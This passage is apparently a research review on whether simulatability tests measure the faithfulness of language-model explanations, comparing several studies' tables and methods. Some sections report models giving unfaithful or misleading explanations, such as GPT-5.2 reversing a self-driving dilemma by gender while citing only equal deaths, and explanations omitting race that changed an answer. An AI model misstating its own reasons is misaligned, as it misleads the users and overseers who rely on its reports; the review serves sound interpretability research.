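| Scalar adjustment | 40% | 82% → 84% | 23.4 | 10.0 |

With explanations, people's overall accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

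The judge's gains look much larger, partly because of the scoring. People had to guess, but the judge could abstain, and Hong and Roth counted every abstention as wrong. For follow-ups by GPT-4, explanations raised the share of questions the judge answered from 77% to 92%, but raised its accuracy on those questions only from 86.0% to 88.1%. The last column counts each abstention as half a point, the expected score of a random guess. This cuts most gains by half or more. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about twice as much as GPT-4.1 under the original scoring.

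Hong and Roth conclude that edited questions tend to give more stable gains than questions written by language models. The table doesn't support this, since the judge's gains range from 14.9 to 20.5 points for the model-written questions and from 1.0 to 23.4 points for the edited ones. The paper's results for explanations written after the answer are also hard to use. In several rows for edited questions, the judge's accuracy is higher than the share of questions it answered, which is impossible if abstentions count as wrong.

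The volunteers' comments show that explanations helped some of them, who found a criterion in the explanation and applied it to the new question. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. An explanation also misled one participant, who abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that the model would call police work dangerous.

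The judge, GPT-4.1, was a poor substitute for these people. It gave the same yes-or-no answer as they did on about 57% of the questions, averaged over the seven sets, both with and without explanations.

### Highlights and self-written rationales

Hong and Roth's later study compared a student model with a judge that predicted the answer to a second question about the same passage. The judge, GPT-5-mini, read six forms of explanation for 1,204 pairs of questions. An attribution method produces highlights by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the answer's probability changes. A fixed template then turns the most important sentence or word into an explanation. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exact matches.

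| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Highlights rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Explanations that quoted a whole sentence helped a lot, but single-word explanations did not help. Naming the most important word after quoting the same sentence cut the gain for Llama by almost half. The combined version contains everything in the sentence version, so the loss must come from how the judge used the extra words. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the loss disappeared, but most of the benefit did too, with both versions gaining only 3.9 points.

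For Llama, quoting a randomly chosen sentence gained 4.5 points on average, so about 12 of the 16.9 points come from choosing the important one. But the important sentence may help only because it discusses the subject of both questions. A stronger control would quote the sentence that contains the correct answer to the first question, which can be found without access to the task model.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but little of its benefit was specific to the model that wrote it. Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Mistral's reasoning raised the score for predicting Qwen by 21.8 points, compared with 22.3 for Qwen's own reasoning. Across all combinations, a model's own reasoning was better than another model's by only 0.4 to 5.0 points.

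Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't discuss the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. The explanation revealed the answer to the changed input, so the judge changed its prediction from a date to "not answerable", which was the task model's answer. Using another model's explanation as the baseline would remove much of this effect.

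### Choosing the changes

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that the test's validity depends on how experimenters choose the changed inputs. If a changed input differs too much from the original, the simulator has to guess what information the task model has. They cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but the answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. A wrong prediction wouldn't show that the explanation was wrong about the model's method.

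Automatic edits can also produce inputs that make no sense. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to descriptions of breast cancer patients, some of the new descriptions were medically inconsistent. A model's responses to such cases may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

Very small changes cause a different problem, because a simulator can usually predict the answer to a near-paraphrase by repeating the original answer. Even for contextualised questions, which can look quite different from the originals, a simulator that always did this would be right about 65% of the time. Mayne and colleagues add that changing one feature at a time can't test whether an explanation captures how features interact. For example, a patient's age might matter only if their cholesterol is high.

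They solve this by using real cases. They turn rows of data about patients, employees or bank customers into short descriptions, and pair each one with another row that differs in at most two features. This keeps the changes realistic and small, but it requires data with a fixed set of features, which most questions and documents don't have. They also make sure the neighbouring cases include both correct labels. This doesn't guarantee that the task model's own answers vary, so it would still be useful to report the score a predictor would get by always repeating the original answer.

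Explanations can help only a little when the answers to changed inputs are already easy to predict. If a simulator is right 90% of the time without explanations, even perfect explanations can add only 10 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. But which answers are easy to predict depends on the simulator. GPT-4.1 predicted 82% of answers to the contextualised questions correctly without explanations and gained only 1 point from them, while people gained more on these questions than on any others.

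Discarding every question that the simulator gets right without an explanation would inflate the gain, because the simulator gets some questions right or wrong partly by chance. The baseline on the remaining questions is zero, so any change in the simulator's predictions can only raise the score, even if the explanations are meaningless. It would be safer to select the questions using one set of predictions and measure the baseline with another.

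## Whether simulatability tracks faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues argue that faithful explanations, which describe how the task model works, should help a simulator predict the model's answers on related inputs. If a model diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, for example, an observer who knows this should be better at predicting its answer for a younger patient. They therefore treat the size of the improvement in prediction as a measure of faithfulness.

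The opposing view is that usefulness and faithfulness are separate properties. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the process that led to the output, and their definition doesn't involve an observer. Two models can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently. An accurate explanation of the first model would help a simulator predict the second equally well, even though it would be wrong about how the second works. A simulatability score depends only on outputs, so it can't detect that error.

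As Sia and colleagues summarise their paper, Jacovi and Goldberg concede that no explanation can represent the model's process completely, and they want measures of faithfulness to assess whether an explanation is faithful enough for its users. On this view, usefulness helps decide how much faithfulness people need, but measuring usefulness doesn't replace measuring faithfulness.

### How the two come apart

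Suppose a classifier labels a product review "helpful" if it has more than 100 words and "unhelpful" otherwise. An explanation method that only scores words attributes the "helpful" labels to "however" and "although", which people use mostly in long reviews.

In a hypothetical set of 100 reviews, half are long, and at least one of the two words appears in 45 of the long reviews and 5 of the short ones. Without explanations, a simulator guesses from how informative each review seems and matches the classifier on 70 reviews. With explanations, it learns to predict "helpful" whenever either word appears, and matches on 90. The 20-point gain would hold on any number of new reviews from the same source, but the explanations are still false because the classifier ignores both words.

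The gain disappears when the correlation no longer holds in the inputs. If the next 100 reviews come from writers who use these words in half of their reviews, whatever the length, the simulator's rule matches the classifier on only 50. If the simulator could still have matched 70 without explanations, the explanations lower its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

An explanation can also be true but too complex for people to use. In the hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues, seeing the word weights of a logistic regression barely helped workers predict its outputs, although those weights are the classifier's own parameters and so as faithful as an explanation can be. To apply them exactly, a worker would have to remember one number for every word in a review and add them up. A computer with the full list could do this perfectly, so the same explanation could improve a machine's predictions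 far more than a person's.

A gain is therefore evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that unfaithful explanations would not have produced it. Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, and that 80% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones improve prediction. The probability that an explanation with a gain is faithful is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

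That is barely higher than the 50% we started with. If only 10% of unfaithful explanations passed a stricter test, the probability would be 89%. Estimating these rates requires another way to tell which explanations are faithful.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Sun and colleagues scored their highlights on two common measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness asks whether the task model's output changes when the experimenter masks the highlighted words. Sufficiency asks whether the output stays the same when the experimenter masks everything else. With $f$ for the task model's output, $x$ for the input and $T$ for the highlighted tokens,

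$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \mathbb{1}[f(x \setminus T) \neq f(x)], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \mathbb{1}[f(T) = f(x)]$$

Suppose a highlight marks "dogs" and "animals" in the pair "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors". If masking these two words changes the output from "entailment" to "neutral", the highlight scores 1 for comprehensiveness. If the output is still "entailment" when only these two words remain, it also scores 1 for sufficiency. Sun and colleagues mask or keep one highlighted item, then add the others one by one, and average the results. (The captions of their sufficiency charts describe lower scores as better, apparently because the charts count changed outputs.)

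They compared span pairs, token pairs and single tokens in 12 cases, one for each combination of two task models, two datasets and three attribution methods. The table shows how often each type ranked first. The simulatability column uses the printed scores for highlights marked with symbols.

| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span pairs | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Token pairs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
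| Single tokens | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Simulatability seems to agree with one measure of faithfulness and disagree with the other. Sun and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Spans include words the model doesn't need, such as "through" and "a", and when the number of tokens is fixed, these take the place of words that matter. Masking a span pair therefore changes the output less often. Keeping only the pair leaves the model with coherent phrases, which may be easier to classify than scattered words.

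The highlights that rank first aren't necessarily faithful. On FEVER, span pairs and token pairs both did little or no better than randomly chosen highlights on sufficiency. The measures are also imperfect. Mostly masked text is unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, which alone may change the output. A faithful highlight can also fail on comprehensiveness if the input contains a second, equally good reason for the same output.

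These 12 comparisons can't replace a correlation study. They show only which of three types came first, not by how much. They are not independent, because they reuse the same two models and datasets, and Sun and colleagues built the span pairs from the token-pair scores. The highlights also differed between measures, since the charts for comprehensiveness and sufficiency use up to three span pairs per input, while the simulators received one. Finally, the counts don't show how often span pairs led on both sufficiency and simulatability, which could be in as few as five cases.

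The types also differ in ways unrelated to faithfulness. For BERT on FEVER, the words in span pairs agreed with human annotations better than single tokens did, scoring 67 to 72 against 57 to 61. But random span pairs scored 67.5, so most of this advantage comes from marking whole phrases, regardless of which ones. The advantage in simulatability could have the same cause, but Sun and colleagues did not measure simulatability for random highlights.

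A correlation study would score many explanation methods on simulatability and faithfulness, using the same highlights for both, and check whether methods that score higher on one also score higher on the other. Sun and colleagues don't report a correlation, though their nine combinations of highlight type and attribution method for each model and dataset would be enough for a rough first attempt.

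### Explanations with known differences

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, constructed pairs of explanations in which one should be more faithful than the other. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made two edited versions of a language model, one that treats her as a researcher and one that treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons, so an explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

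In the main experiments, the edit added a new fact to the prompt and an instruction to use it. Zaman and Srivastava also tried editing the model's parameters. Most of the explanations came from templates or another language model, because the edited models' own explanations often didn't mention the edited fact.

They built similar pairs for three other tasks. In one, a model completes an analogy such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___", either because both cities are capitals or because each city is in its country. In another, it counts the fruits in a list. If an edit turns "countertop" into a fruit and "grape" into furniture, the total stays the same but the reason for it changes. In the third, the model answers questions that take several steps.

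For each metric $F$, they calculated how often the faithful explanation $u$ scores higher than the unfaithful explanation $v$, over the set $Z$ of all pairs. They call this causal diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbb{1}[F(u) > F(v)]$$

Scores drawn at random from a continuous range would give 0.5. The table compares simulatability with four of the other metrics, for Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B.

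| | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Inserted words | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

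The second metric inserts a random word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. CC-SHAP measures whether the same parts of the input contribute to the answer and to the explanation. Of the last two metrics, one replaces the model's reasoning with dots and the other rewords it, and both measure how much the probability of the model's answer changes. If the reasoning is faithful, the probability should change a lot when the reasoning is replaced and little when it is reworded.

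The faithful explanation gets the higher simulatability score in fewer than 8% of pairs, but the formula counts ties as failures, and this experiment makes ties very likely. The simulator, Llama-3.2-3B, reads the explanation and answers the same question that the edited model answered. Both "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" lead it to answer "No". Both explanations therefore score 1 if the simulator answered "Yes" without an explanation, and 0 if it had already answered "No".

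A value near zero therefore probably means that simulatability rarely distinguishes the two explanations, not that it favours the unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava don't report how often the unfaithful explanation scored higher, so we can't rule out the second possibility.

Their other results show how much ties can matter. On fact checking with Qwen, the filler metric scores 0.824 when it uses the change in probability, but 0.008 when it records only whether the answer changed. They did not test a version of simulatability that uses the simulator's probabilities. Such a version would break many ties, but it would not solve the main problem, because both explanations would still support the same answer.

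A changed question could separate them. Asked "Is Rihanna a researcher?", the first edited model should answer "Yes", and only the faithful explanation would lead a simulator to predict that. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using forward simulation to test faithfulness when the simulator reads the explanation of the output it has to predict. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) and Sun and colleagues' highlight scores both use that design. The result isn't evidence against counterfactual simulation.

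The experiment also depends on the edits working. To check them, Zaman and Srivastava measured how well the edited model predicts the text of each explanation, and expected it to predict the faithful one better. This held for almost all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may often be wrong for analogies. Even a successful edit only guarantees that the model has the new fact, not that it used the fact to answer.

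The other metrics are not reliable enough to judge simulatability against. None scores significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Paraphrasing comes closest, doing so in five of eight tests. Simulatability hardly changed with model size, staying at or below 0.02 for Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

### Testing the explanation on the task model

Sia and colleagues object to any measure of faithfulness that relies on a simulator. Replacing the simulator can change the score even when the task model and the explanation stay the same. This happened to LAS when Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa. If faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, the choice of simulator shouldn't affect it.

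Sia and colleagues' rewriting method needs no simulator because it runs the task model itself on the changed input. Suppose a classifier outputs "contradiction" for a premise about dogs running and the hypothesis "The pets are sitting", and the explanation is "Running is not sitting". Replacing "sitting" with "running" should change the output to "entailment". If it doesn't, the explanation fails the test.

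In their experiment, explanations generated from the label alone scored higher on LAS than those generated from the full example, but this doesn't prove that LAS failed to detect a loss of faithfulness. The generator was a fine-tuned GPT-2, separate from the image-and-text classifier whose outputs it explained. Its explanations might not have reflected the classifier's computation even when it received the full input, so the experiment had no explanations known to be faithful.

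The rewriting method is also limited, because it assumes that the explanation expresses a logical relation. Suppose a classifier outputs "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words. Changing "dog" to "animal" might reduce the overlap enough to change the output, which would correctly show that the explanation "The dog is an animal" is unfaithful. But the true explanation, that the sentences share most of their words, doesn't specify any word to replace, so the method can't test it.

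### Normalised simulatability gain

The strongest evidence for a link between simulatability and faithfulness comes from Mayne and colleagues, who use changed inputs and control for generic information. In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say they wanted a new metric because recent models rarely fall for the misleading cues used in an older test. That test adds a cue to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and checks whether a model that changes its answer admits that the cue influenced it. Few recent models change their answers, so the test has few cases to check. They also say they are testing whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, regardless of whether writing it helped produce the answer.

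Their metric, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), divides the gain by the room left above the baseline. With $A_0$ for the simulator's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ for its accuracy with them,

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For the smallest Qwen 3 model, explanations raise accuracy from 65.73% to 69.51%. The gain is 3.78 points out of a possible 34.27, so NSG is 11.0%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most of the cases describe patients, employees, bank customers or people from a 1994 census, and the rest are moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as simulators, and four of them were also among the 18 tested models. The table shows six of the tested models, including some of the most capable available in late 2025.

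| Task model | Without explanations (%) | With explanations (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73 | 69.51 | 3.78 | 11.03 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.18 | 81.44 | 10.27 | 35.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37 | 81.19 | 10.82 | 36.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50 | 82.05 | 9.55 | 34.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00 | 81.38 | 7.38 | 28.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62 | 79.68 | 8.06 | 28.38 |

All 18 models have a significant positive gain. At best, explanations reduce the simulators' errors by a little over a third, counting the new errors they cause. Larger Qwen models score higher, but the proprietary models show no clear trend with size, and a small model, Gemma 3 4B, has the highest score in the study.

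Normalising the gain doesn't remove its dependence on the simulator. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with Qwen3-32B as the simulator and from 79.4% to 84.2% with Gemini 3 Flash. These figures imply NSGs of about 34% and 23%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two simulators answered different numbers of questions, but Sia and colleagues' objection to simulators seems to apply here too. The simulators agree more closely on which models' explanations help most, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

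The study may also contain a real example of faithful text that is hard to use. For the Qwen models, the simulators gained less from the model's full chain of thought than from the explanation it gave the user. The chains of thought averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations. The chain of thought may well be closer to the process that produced the answer, but its length could make the relevant parts harder to find. The prompts also asked for the important features only in the explanation, which gave the explanation another advantage.

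### Explanations from other models

Any sensible text about heart disease might help a simulator predict a diagnosis, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models in each family and excluded simulators related to either the task model or the model that wrote the replacement.

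| Family | NSG with own explanations (%) | NSG with another model's (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations help more than another model's in every family, and all five differences are statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the changed case, the employee had more education and more years at the company. All five simulators predicted GPT-5.2's answer correctly with its own explanation and incorrectly with Claude's.

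But another model's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the NSG, so little of it depends on the model explaining itself. With baseline accuracy of around 72%, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG is only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

This control excludes generic information from the difference between the two conditions, but not from the headline scores of 11% to 37%, and it can't show how much of those scores is generic. Two models that give the same answer may have the same reasons for it, in which case one model's explanation is partly faithful to the other. The 88% to 95% could therefore reflect general knowledge about the task, reasons the models share, or both.

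Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. For reasoning models, that knowledge might only be access to their own reasoning traces. The Gemma models don't produce such traces, so Mayne and colleagues take these models' smaller advantage as evidence of introspection. But the advantage could have a simpler cause. A model that has learned to associate chest pain with heart disease may use this association both to make a diagnosis and to explain it. The explanation would then help predict the model's answers even if the model had no access to how it reached that diagnosis.

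One could test this by asking the same model how to diagnose heart disease in general, without showing it a patient, and giving that text to the simulator. If the text helped the simulator as much as the explanation of a specific answer, the advantage would come from the model's general beliefs. Another useful control would be the same model's explanation of its answer for an unrelated patient.

Some of the gain may also come from explanations making simulators less likely to predict a change of answer. When the task model's answer stayed the same, simulators without explanations wrongly predicted a different one in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the simulator. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues interpret the reduction as explanations correcting a bias. That may be right, but a text that merely argued for the original answer might have the same effect.

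Using realistic cases can also make false explanations harder to detect. Mayne and colleagues criticise an earlier method for producing an executive on a low salary, a combination that doesn't occur in the data, but such a case would expose a model whose decisions depend on salary when its explanation cites position. Their own pairs can separate two correlated features only where the data contain people who differ in one but not the other. A false explanation that cites a close correlate of the real cause, like the one for the length-based classifier, could therefore earn a high NSG.

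### Misleading explanations

Even when explanations improve prediction on average, some can make it worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. They don't report how often all five were wrong without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

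In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would avoid intervening when the number of deaths was equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although its explanation hadn't mentioned gender. The model answered each question only once, so the reversal could be due to chance, but this is less likely because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

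The model's inconsistent answers explain only part of the simulators' errors. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that a simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the measured value of 35.6%.

Explanations can also omit something that matters. In one income prediction, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but its answer changed when both changed. Across the income cases, however, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures come from models' difficulty in describing how the important features affect their answers, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

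The moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of 33.7% over all the datasets but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where they made the simulators considerably worse at predicting its answers. Someone who relied on the model's overall average would trust its explanations of moral choices, even though those explanations harm prediction the most.
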